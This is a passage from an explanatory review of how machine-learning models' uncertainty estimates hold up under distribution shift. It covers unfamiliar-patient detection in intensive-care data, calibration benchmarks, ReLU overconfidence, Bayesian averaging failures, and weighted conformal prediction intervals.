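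A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct each patient's data rather than predict death, was better at detecting the groups. It tends to reconstruct unusual patients' data badly. Its AUC was above 0.5 for every group, so each group differed at least slightly from the training data.

Ulmer and colleagues extended these tests to eight kinds of classifier, four measures of uncertainty and a second dataset, eICU. Nearly every method failed on every group except newborns, who appeared only in the Boston data. About 70% of the input features differed significantly between newborns and the other patients, the highest share for any group in that dataset, compared with 31% for women. However, a high share did not guarantee detection. Planned admissions in eICU were hard to detect although 81% of their features differed.

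In a dataset of this size, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so a share of 31% doesn't imply large differences. Suppose that the average of some feature differs between 9,510 women and 11,629 men by a twentieth of a standard deviation. This difference would easily pass the significance test that Ulmer and colleagues used, but if the feature follows a normal distribution, using it to tell women from men gives an AUC of only 0.51. Many small differences can add up, but the models used only 14 kinds of measurement, such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, which did not include sex, age or ethnicity.

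### Small and large shifts

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, ran the largest comparison. They tested seven methods that model the training inputs directly and 17 that rely on a trained classifier. They applied each of the 17 to three types of network, for a total of 58 combinations. The data came from eICU and from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston dataset. The table compares the best AUC of any combination with the AUC for a standard network's plain confidence.

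| Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best AUC | Standard network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| eICU, women | Men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| eICU, white | Other ethnicities | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-IV, women | Men | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| MIMIC-IV, same-day surgery | Other admissions | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiovascular unit | Other units | 0.80 | 0.66 |
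| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The "best" column overstates how well a method chosen in advance would do, because it reports the best of 58 methods after the fact, and a different method scored highest in almost every row. Even so, no method reliably detected a change in age or sex. Differences between hospital units were easier to detect, and the best methods easily detected patients from another dataset.

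The study's inputs included age and sex. If the researchers kept age as an input when they split patients by age, a single rule based on age would have separated the groups perfectly. The detectors may have missed the difference because age was one of several hundred inputs.

Plain confidence can fail badly, as the last row shows. An AUC of 0.13 means that in 87 out of 100 pairs, the network was more confident about the patient from the unfamiliar dataset than about the one from its own. The type of network made a difference. With a transformer, a network that learns which inputs to consider together, the same confidence score had an AUC of 0.66 in that row and 0.74 in the row above.

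*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral et al., 2021) reports much better results on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. The researchers tested models of the training inputs but not classifier uncertainty, which earlier work had found unreliable. Most of the unfamiliar patients were people for whom nobody would have used the prediction model. The model estimates the risk of death or readmission after discharge, so its training patients were about to leave intensive care. The unfamiliar patients included some who were on a ventilator, receiving drugs to support their blood pressure, or several days from discharge.

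The best method, a normalising flow, learns to transform the training data into a simple bell-shaped distribution and flags patients who fall in its tails. It had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on the blood-pressure drugs and above 0.90 for COVID-19 patients. But it also scored above 0.90 for patients only suspected of having COVID-19. Both groups' records came from a separate data collection set up during the pandemic, so the method may have detected differences in how hospitals recorded or treated patients at the time, as well as the disease itself.

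### Impossible readings

Some shifts are errors in the data. Ulmer and colleagues picked one input feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this with 100 different features. Larger factors should make the corruption easier to notice, but most classifiers became less uncertain as the factor grew, and their AUC for detecting the corrupted patients dropped far below 0.5. The two exceptions among the eight classifiers were an ensemble whose training pulls each member towards a different random starting point, and a Bayesian network that also predicted deaths poorly.

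Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test with factors up to 1,000. On eICU, the AUC for a standard network's confidence fell from 0.41 to 0.27 to 0.14, while the transformer's rose from 0.51 to 0.56 to 0.71. The AUC for a score based on distance from the training data, applied to the standard network, rose from 0.69 to 0.83 to 0.89.

Meijerink and colleagues found the same problem in their ensembles and offer a partial defence. A body temperature of 100 °C is impossible, but a very high predicted risk is reasonable from a model that has learned that risk rises with temperature. This defence works only if the patient really is very hot. If the thermometer is broken, the patient may be well, and the model will assign a probability near 1 to the wrong outcome. A hospital can catch this kind of error without any uncertainty estimate by rejecting physically impossible readings.

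### Picking out a group versus avoiding errors

Jesson and colleagues' infant study and Meijerink and colleagues' intensive-care study both used Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes, so the technique alone cannot explain why one result was good and the other poor. The infant study measured the error that remained after the model withheld its most uncertain predictions, while the intensive-care study mainly measured whether uncertainty could be used to identify members of the missing group.

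Uncertainty estimates can flag likely errors without flagging patients of an unfamiliar kind, and vice versa. Suppose that half of the test patients belong to a group B that was missing from the training data. In each half, the model is uncertain about 20% of patients. It is wrong about 40% of those and 5% of the rest, so its overall error is 12%. Withholding the uncertain predictions reduces the error to 5%, but the uncertainty is distributed identically in both groups, so the AUC for detecting B is exactly 0.5.

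Now suppose the model is more uncertain about every patient in B than about any other patient, but is wrong about 12% of patients in B and 12% of the rest. The AUC for detecting B is 1, but withholding every prediction for B leaves the error rate at 12%.

Something close to both cases occurred in the Boston data. On ordinary test patients, withholding the ensembles' most uncertain predictions improved the ranking of patients by risk, provided that deaths had extra weight in training. Withholding the patients the autoencoder scored as most unusual made the ranking slightly worse. Meijerink and colleagues suggest that this is because some of the sickest patients are unusual but easy to predict. The ensembles were therefore better at avoiding errors, even though the autoencoder was better at detecting groups the model had not seen.

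Meijerink and colleagues also checked how well the models predicted deaths in the groups missing from the training data. The ensembles were generally more uncertain about groups for which their predictions were worse. The researchers think this is probably more important than detecting every new group.

The figures from Ulmer and colleagues support this view, up to a point. Their standard network had an AUC of about 0.85 for predicting deaths among patients like those it was trained on. In the Boston data, it did just as well on men when it was trained without them, and had an AUC of 0.88 for planned admissions. For newborns its AUC was about 0.35, so it tended to give higher risks to babies who survived than to those who died. Newborns were also the only group that the uncertainty estimates flagged.

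The models also transferred well between the two datasets. A two-dimensional map of the patients showed almost no overlap between eICU and the Boston data, but networks trained on either one had an AUC of 0.87 on the other. A perfect detector would have withheld every one of those predictions. (The networks could still have been badly calibrated.)

Emergency admissions are the most worrying case. When they were missing from the training data, the standard network's AUC for predicting their deaths was only 0.74. Ulmer and colleagues found that the network's uncertainty barely helped to identify these patients, and warn that a hospital might treat several of them before anyone noticed the problem. Part of the poor performance may come from a lack of data, since removing emergency admissions leaves about 2,000 training stays with roughly 70 deaths, but a doctor would still need a warning.

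Meijerink and colleagues had found emergency admissions the easiest group to detect in the same Boston data. One difference between the studies is that Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight in training. If that explains the different results, then whether doctors would receive a warning depended on a training choice unrelated to unfamiliar patients.

The shift was also probably much larger in the infant study than for most of the groups in the intensive-care studies. A classifier could predict the mothers' marital status with 75% accuracy, so the two groups of mothers differed substantially. This accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83 if the classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each group. The comparison is rough because that classifier was trained on labelled examples of both groups, while the intensive-care detectors were trained without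 any examples of the missing group.

Two other differences favoured the infant study. It had only about 230 training cases, so much of the error came from a lack of data, which is what epistemic uncertainty should measure. The intensive-care networks usually learned from thousands of stays. The infant researchers also compared the predictions with the true expected effects, so random noise in the outcomes did not count as error, whereas whether a particular intensive-care patient dies is partly a matter of chance.

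Even so, the infant study does not show that uncertainty protected the unmarried mothers. It reports the average error over both groups, but not how many unmarried mothers the policy rejected or how accurate the predictions were for those who remained. If equal numbers of patients from a familiar group and a missing group remained after rejection, errors of 2% for the familiar group and 8% for the missing one would average 5%. A hospital that wanted to protect the missing group would have to measure that group's error separately.

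### When a new group should not raise an alarm

Some researchers argue that a good detector should ignore new groups. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, study tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which use a table of labelled examples to predict the labels of new rows without further training. In their example, an online marketplace sorts listings into categories. The model should accept a listing from a new seller in a known category, which is a covariate shift, and reject a listing only if its category is new.

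Existing detectors often fail to distinguish known classes from new sources and classes the model never saw. In one gesture-classification task, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known gestures from familiar sources, 0.51 for known gestures from new sources, and 0.76 for a gesture missing from its examples. The model was therefore less confident about known gestures from new sources, which it should have accepted, than about the missing gesture, which it should have rejected. The problem in intensive care was nearly the reverse, since models there were often just as confident about new groups as about familiar ones.

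Wu and colleagues correct for this by building a held-out-group test into the detector. They remove some sellers or other sources from the examples, score them with the model as if they were new, and use the results to learn which scores are normal for a new source. The detector then compares each new case with that standard. On 14 datasets, it did better than 16 existing detectors, and its AUC was 7.4 points higher than that of a nearest-neighbour method tuned to tolerate new sources.

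However, a prediction can be wrong even for a known category. The method also assumes that future sources will resemble those in the examples. A hospital could hold out each of its wards in turn to learn how uncertain a model normally is about a new ward, but if the hospital has only treated adults, the results would not show how uncertain the model should be about a child.

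## Does a classifier's confidence stay trustworthy as the shift grows?

A group of patients is either in the training data or missing from it, so holding out a group tests a classifier under only one size of shift. With photographs, researchers can increase the shift gradually, for example by adding more blur, and see whether a classifier's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy.

### The 2019 benchmark

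In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind. They trained networks on the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, each at five intensities. They also rotated handwritten digits and scrambled entries in online advertising records.

The methods included a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, variational inference and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's scores by a single number, T, before converting them to probabilities. If T is 2, a score of 4 becomes 2, and the confidence drops from 98% to 88%. The predicted class stays the same. Developers choose the T that best fits held-out cases from the source population.

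The main measure of calibration was the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. If half the predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is five percentage points.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, across the corrupted versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of those versions exceeded.

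| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruption but much less well on severe corruption. Suppose a network is right about 88% of the clean images that receive a score of 4, so the developers set the temperature T to 2. If blur cuts the accuracy at that score to 65%, T should be about 6.5, but the developers can't learn this from clean images. On the advertising records, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median error from 9.7 points to 11.3.

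Ensembles did best on most measures. Averaging the members' predictions lowers the confidence wherever the members disagree. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or large shifts, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Five members gave most of the benefit.

The ranking was different on handwritten digits, where variational inference coped best with large shifts. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on larger problems, and they warn that results on digits are a poor guide to results elsewhere. Ensembles also left plenty of room for improvement. In a test on bacterial DNA, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right, even for the best method. (Many of the sequences came from bacteria that were not among the possible answers, so any prediction for them was wrong.)

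### Recalibrating with inputs from the target

Developers can do better if they have inputs from the target population, even without outcomes. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) choose T using importance-weighted source cases. In the two-group example, the model gave every prediction 93.5% confidence. Its weighted accuracy on the source cases is 84.5%, which is the correct confidence for the target.

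This requires overlap, like every use of importance weights. Where overlap is poor, Park and colleagues train the network to represent the inputs with features that make the two populations hard to tell apart. This keeps the weights moderate, but if the features leave out something that affects the outcome, they can create a conditional shift, which the weights cannot correct.

### Real shifts and pretrained models

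Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes that occur when a model is in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 networks on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. The tasks included mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from a different dataset, and two BREEDS benchmarks, in which the test images show subclasses absent from the training data.

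Networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are pretrained on very large image collections, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. In a further test, this advantage was attributed to the pretraining and not to the models' size. However, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger pretraining collections both tended to help. Pretraining may help because the pretraining images included some like those in the shifted test set. The shift would then be smaller for a pretrained model, and the benefit might not extend to images unlike any in its pretraining data.

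Ensembles still improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated overall. For single networks, the most effective step was to add pictures of textures to the images used for calibration, about one for every ten. This helped even on medical images, which are unrelated to the textures, probably because the textures belong to none of the classes and so calibrating with them lowers confidence everywhere. That would also explain why the method often made calibration worse on familiar images, and why it often harmed ensembles, whose averaging had already lowered their confidence.

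Pretraining has not solved the problem for language models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) fine-tunes a language model while learning a distribution over the added weights, and compares this with adjusting the confidence after fine-tuning. Adjusting the confidence afterward gave the best calibration on questions similar to the training questions, but learning a distribution did better on three of four more distant subjects. Even so, the calibration error with a learned distribution was 11.1 points on computer science, 12.9 on health and 16.5 on law.

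Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine approximate Bayesian methods in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained networks to tell waking from two kinds of sleep using day-long recordings from ordinary mice, then tested them on mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. The best methods combined several independently trained networks, as ensembles do, while the weaker ones used variations of a single trained network.

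Averaging generally improved accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar recordings but made only a modest difference on familiar ones. It often helped detect faulty signals and unfamiliar recordings, but it did not help predict where two human scorers would disagree, possibly because they disagree about ambiguous signals, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Some of the unfamiliar groups had only four recordings, so the results for each of those groups are uncertain.

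### Why confidence can grow with distance

In these benchmarks, confidence usually fell under shift, but not as fast as accuracy. For some inputs, confidence rises. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces that join where units switch on or off.

Suppose patients with a blood marker x near 2 are ill, while those near 0 or 4 are healthy. A network with two ReLUs could learn the score

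s(x) = −3 + 3 · max(0, x) − 6 · max(0, x − 2)

The score is −3 at x = 0, rises to 3 at x = 2 and returns to −3 at x = 4. The network is correct at all three points, with about 95% confidence. No unit switches on or off beyond x = 2, so the score keeps falling by 3 for each increase of 1 in x. No training case had a marker above 4, yet the network is 99.99% confident that a patient at x = 6 is healthy, and at x = 10 its predicted probability of illness is below one in a billion.

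Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in nearly every direction. The network has a finite number of linear pieces, so an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays on one piece. From there each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the probability of the class with the highest rate approaches 1. Temperature scaling only delays this. With T = 3, the score at x = 10 is still −7, a confidence of 99.9%.

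This probably explains a result from the intensive-care studies, where most classifiers became more confident as Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a patient's reading by larger and larger factors. Images are less exposed to this problem because pixel values have a maximum. However, Hein and colleagues brightened images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident about them, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The network was still over 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

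### Remedies for distant inputs

Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to noise images, including the nearby variants of each image that raised confidence most. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80% to 26%. Its average confidence was still 76% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but of different classes. The method therefore worked on images very unlike the training data, but not on more similar ones.

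Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, add uncertainty to the weights of the last layer only. In the simplest case, the score is mx, and the slope m has a standard deviation of σ. Averaging over the possible slopes gives approximately the score

mx / √(1 + πσ²x²/8)

For large x, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to x, so the score levels off at m/(σ√(π/8)). With m = 3 and σ = 1, the confidence cannot exceed 99.2%. With σ = 3 the limit is 83%, but the confidence at x = 1, where there may be plenty of training data, also falls from 95% to 80%. Developers therefore have to trade a lower limit at large x against higher confidence at x = 1. The method does not move the point where the probability is 50%, so it leaves the accuracy of a two-class model unchanged.

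A third remedy adds an extra class meaning "none of these". *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version in which this class's score depends on the squares of the features in the network's last layer, while the other scores depend on the features themselves. Far from the training data, the squares grow faster, so the extra class gets the highest score. The network also trains on a separate set of unfamiliar images, to help it recognise those closer to the training data.

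Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network separately for each input, already keeps the scores within bounds. Transformers commonly use layer normalisation, which may be why the transformer tested by Azizmalayeri and colleagues became less confident when readings were multiplied, while the standard network became more confident. But a bounded score can still correspond to a confidence of 99.9%.

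### When a better Bayesian approximation does worse

Dropout, ensembles and variational inference are at best rough approximations to a Bayesian neural network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found that closer approximations often cope worse with shift.

The study used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples networks from something close to the exact posterior distribution but is so slow that even small networks took hours on eight processors. It compared this method with ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable set of weights and penalises large weights.

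In one experiment, a Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one on familiar CIFAR-10 images. On heavily pixelated images, however, it was right 44% of the time, against 69% for the ordinary network. On images of handwritten digits with added fog or brightness, one type of Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Bayesian networks did beat a single ordinary network on a second collection of everyday photographs, though not an ensemble.

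The cause is easiest to see in the digit images, which have black borders. Black pixels have a value of zero, so the weight for a border pixel is always multiplied by zero and has no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore contain no information about that weight. Its posterior distribution is the same as its prior, so each sampled network has a random weight for that pixel.

Suppose 100 border pixels are always black in training, the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.2, and fog raises these pixels to 0.5. The input to a first-layer unit then shifts by a different random amount in each sampled network, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.

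Averaging the networks does not remove this noise, because their units are not linear. For example, a ReLU whose input is 0 without the fog outputs 0. If the fog adds 1 to that input in half of the networks and subtracts 1 in the other half, the ReLU outputs 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average is 0.5 instead of 0. The shifts would cancel out in a model that is linear in its weights.

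Removing the border pixels would not be enough, because the same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs is constant in training. If two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright in the training data, adding 3 to one weight and subtracting 3 from the other changes no training prediction. But if noise makes one pixel brighter than the other by 0.1, the altered weights change the unit's input by 0.3. This fits the finding that Bayesian networks were especially vulnerable to noise and did better on rotated or rescaled digits, since rotation and rescaling mostly preserve the relations between neighbouring pixels.

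Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to images of digits in particular directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least hurt the Bayesian network but had little effect on the ordinary one. The two networks did about equally well when the noise was along the 50 directions in which the images varied most.

Ordinary training avoids this problem because it penalises large weights. The penalty shrinks every weight towards zero, and no training case counteracts it for the weights on border pixels. Whatever appears at the border then has no effect on the trained network's predictions. Without the penalty, these weights would keep their random starting values. An ensemble averages networks trained this way, so it avoids the problem too. Dropout also stays close to ordinary training, which helps explain why these rougher approximations did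 well in earlier benchmarks.

### Is the prior at fault, or the averaging?

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior, which they call EmpCov, that makes a first-layer weight small in any direction in which the training inputs hardly vary. The prior variance in a direction is

α × (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a very small number. For a border pixel that is always black, only ε remains. If ε is 0.0001, the standard deviation of the shift in the fog example falls from 1 to 0.05.

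The new prior, EmpCov, improved accuracy under most shifts for a simple network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, bringing both close to ensembles. It helped most with noise and with images from other collections. But when the contrast of the CIFAR-10 images changed, the Bayesian network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one. For a convolutional network on digits, EmpCov alone made little difference, and the researchers needed a second prior that limits the sum of the weights.

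Defenders of Bayesian methods can reasonably blame the prior, because changing it while keeping the averaging removed much of the problem. The Bayesian network can also use the weights that ordinary training finds, so it is capable of good predictions. But the original prior gave border pixels the same importance as central ones, and averaging carried that assumption into the predictions. This fix works only if the new prior is right about features that never varied in training. Priors that merely allow more large weights did not help, as *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) also notes.

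Other defenders think the standard prior is reasonable. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, cite recent Bayesian networks that performed very well with it. They also argue that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training, and that earlier studies explored too few of the possible networks. On CIFAR-10, a newer sampling method was 91% accurate, against 90% for an ensemble. But most of their comparisons use data similar to the training data, where Izmailov and colleagues had also found that Bayesian networks did well. Better sampling would not solve the border-pixel problem, because even the exact posterior leaves the weights on those pixels random. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), which used far more sampling than earlier work, found that surplus parameters make the distribution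 of the weights follow the prior, so the choice of prior may matter more in large networks.

### Fewer errors or better warnings?

The pixelated images show that a Bayesian network can be less accurate under shift, but accuracy does not measure whether a network is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose one model is 90% accurate on a new population and always 99% confident, while another is 60% accurate and always 60% confident. The second is perfectly calibrated, but most people would rather use the first. Neither model's confidence helps decide which predictions to pass to a person, because each model is equally confident in all its predictions.

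The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. It rewards both accuracy and calibration, and lower is better. Counting only the probability of the predicted class, it is 0.098 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Accuracy and calibration also diverged in Ovadia and colleagues' advertising test. The ensemble had the best median Brier score under shift, but its median calibration error was 10.0 points, slightly worse than the plain network's 9.7.

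A model that is often wrong can also have appropriately low confidence. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, without any training on the task at hand. It identified aircraft types correctly only 36% of the time, but its calibration error was 6.6 points, so its confidence was also low. On satellite images it was right 64% of the time, but its calibration error was larger, at 9.1 points.

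Sommer and Rügamer report a similar contrast for a fine-tuned language model. Sampling the model's weights instead of training them once raised the AUC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, but made its predictions of English text slightly worse.

The same choice applies to the border pixels. Ignoring them is right if only fog ever appears there. But if a tumour appears in a part of the scan that was black in every training image, an ordinarily trained network may ignore it and be as confident as usual. Under the original prior, the sampled networks would give that region different random weights, and their disagreement could alert a doctor. EmpCov would suppress most of this disagreement along with the noise.

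## Can prediction intervals keep their promise on a new population?

A 95% prediction interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases. Bayesian networks and ensembles can produce such intervals, but they don't guarantee that the intervals are wide enough, even for cases like those in the training data. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, guarantees that coverage under certain conditions. It works with any model, but its basic form requires new cases to come from the same population as the cases used to set the interval's width.

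### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of cases the model did not train on. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days patients will stay, and the hospital knows how long 99 calibration patients stayed. It measures how far each prediction was from the actual stay, sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest. If that error is 3 days, the interval for every new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 3 days.

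This works if the new patient and the other 99 are exchangeable, because the new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true stay if that rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95%. A poor model makes larger errors and so gets a wider interval, but the probability is still 95%.

With n calibration cases, the rule takes the error with rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. If n is below 19, this rank is higher than n, so no observed error is large enough and the interval has to be infinite. For a classifier, the same procedure gives a set of labels instead of a range.

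The argument fails if the new patient comes from a different population. Suppose that in the two-group example, intervals of ±3 days contain the true stay for 98% of A and 68% of B. Coverage is then 95% in the source population, where A makes up 90%, but only 77% in the target population, where A makes up 30%.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested 95% conformal intervals on nine standard regression datasets after reweighting the test cases along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even small shifts often reduced coverage below 95%, sometimes far below.

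### Weighting the calibration errors

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee with importance weights. Imagine seeing all n + 1 cases, inputs and outcomes included, without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the new case's input comes from q instead of p, so the probability density of the data with case i as the new one is

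q(xᵢ) · p(yᵢ | xᵢ) · [product of p(xⱼ) · p(yⱼ | xⱼ) over the other n cases]

= w(xᵢ) · [product of p(xⱼ) · p(yⱼ | xⱼ) over all n + 1 cases]

The last product is the same whichever case is new, so the probability that case i is the new one is its weight, w(xᵢ), divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights.

The method gives each calibration error this share instead of 1/(n + 1). It treats the new case's error as infinite because it is unknown. It then goes through the errors from smallest to largest and stops when their shares reach a total of 95%. With the correct weights and overlap, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The method needs only the relative sizes of the weights, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the shares.

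Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. They created a shift by sampling test cases according to a known formula, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights, and to 91.0% with weights from a classifier that separates source from target. Coverage with weighting varied more from trial to trial than ordinary coverage did without the shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

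This was a favourable test, with only five inputs and good overlap. One of the two classifiers, a logistic regression, also had exactly the right form for the shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a 100% probability that a case came from the target, which would have made that case's weight infinite. The researchers therefore limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

### When the interval is infinite

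The calculation treats the new case's error as infinite. If the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, the calibration cases have less than 95%, so a 95% interval has to be infinite. With 100 calibration cases of weight 1, a new case of weight 5 has 5/105 of the total, or 4.8%, so its interval is finite and set by the largest calibration error. If the new case's weight is 6, its share is 6/106, or 5.7%, and the interval is infinite.

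An infinite interval amounts to abstention. In the two-group example with 1,000 calibration cases, 100 of them from B, a new member of B has a weight of 7 and 0.7% of the total weight. If the calibration set contained 10 members of B, a new member would have a weight of 70 and a share of 70/1,070, or 6.5%, so the method would abstain on every new member of B. If B were absent from the source, the calibration set would contain no members of B, and the true weight of a new member would be infinite.

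Infinite intervals always contain the true value, so they count toward the coverage guarantee. A method that returns infinite intervals for 85% of cases can miss the true value in a third of the rest and still have 95% coverage overall.

### Coverage within a group

The guarantee is also an average over the target population. Suppose weighting widens the hospital's intervals to ±6 days, which covers everyone in A and 93% of B, for an average of 95%. To guarantee 95% coverage for B, the hospital could calibrate on members of B alone, but it would need at least 19 of them.

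No practical method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual input under all possible distributions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that the intervals would need infinite average length, unless some exact inputs occur repeatedly.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that has memorised its training cases, which make up 90% of the population, and has learned nothing that applies to the rest. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by including the correct label for every memorised case and missing it for all the others.

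### Stronger and broader guarantees

The ordinary guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. A hospital that draws unusually easy calibration patients will have intervals that are too narrow for as long as it uses that calibration set. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) offers a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, the error rate stays below a chosen limit.

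The method turns source cases into a target sample by keeping each case with a probability proportional to its weight. In the two-group example, it would keep all 100 members of B and one in 21 members of A, or about 43, which matches the target's mix of 70% B and 30% A. It then makes the prediction sets large enough that even a cautious upper estimate of their error is below the limit. If the weights are uncertain, it uses the highest plausible weight for cases where the set misses the true answer and the lowest for the rest.

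Park and colleagues tested this on pictures from 345 classes, with an error limit of 10%. On infographics, uncorrected prediction sets left out the correct label 36% of the time, compared with 11.4% for weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights. The new method's error was 7.8%, but its sets contained 216 of the 345 labels on average. Sets had to be large to meet the limit because the network's single best guess was wrong for 71% of the infographics.

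Cauchois and colleagues use no weights and protect against every shift up to a chosen size. They measure size with an f-divergence, a family of distances between distributions based on the ratio of their densities, and take a higher quantile of the calibration errors. The level of that quantile depends only on the size of the shift and the coverage wanted. With the chi-squared divergence, one such distance, protecting against any shift up to the size of a rise in B's share from 10% to 20% requires the 98.7% quantile instead of the 95% one. For a rise to 70%, it requires the 99.94% quantile, and a finite interval then needs over 1,600 calibration cases.

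Someone still has to choose how large a shift to allow for. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for regions where coverage is poor, then allowing for a shift large enough that the intervals reach the intended coverage there. They call this approach well motivated but heuristic, and it relies on regions that appear in the calibration data.

### A limit on lost coverage

How much coverage does an unknown shift cost? Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derive a limit that holds for any kind of shift, including conditional shift. The calibration cases have weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the developers fix in advance without looking at the data. The coverage falls short of its target by at most

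Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping calibration case i with the new case would change the distribution of the whole dataset. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the distributions that produced the two cases.

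In the two-group example, t is 0.6, so dᵢ is at most 0.84 and the limit allows coverage to fall by up to 84 points. It actually fell by 18 points, from 95% to 77%. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter limit that compares only the model's errors, which can be much more useful if the shift affects inputs the model ignores.

The limit helps developers choose weights when a population drifts over time. Suppose 50 calibration cases are recent, with t = 0.01, and 50 are old, with t = 0.2. With equal weights, the limit on lost coverage is about 19 points. Reducing the weight of the old cases to 0.1 lowers the limit to 5 points, but the effective sample size also drops from 100 to 60. In records of Australian electricity use, weighting recent cases more heavily kept coverage near 90% during a long period when the coverage of ordinary intervals fell far below that.

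If the population has not changed, fixed weights do not reduce coverage. Importance weights computed from the inputs might, because errors in estimating them can imply a shift where none exists. However, fixed weights do not help when a case comes from a population that shares no inputs with the calibration set. Every t is then 1, and a complete loss of coverage is within the limit.

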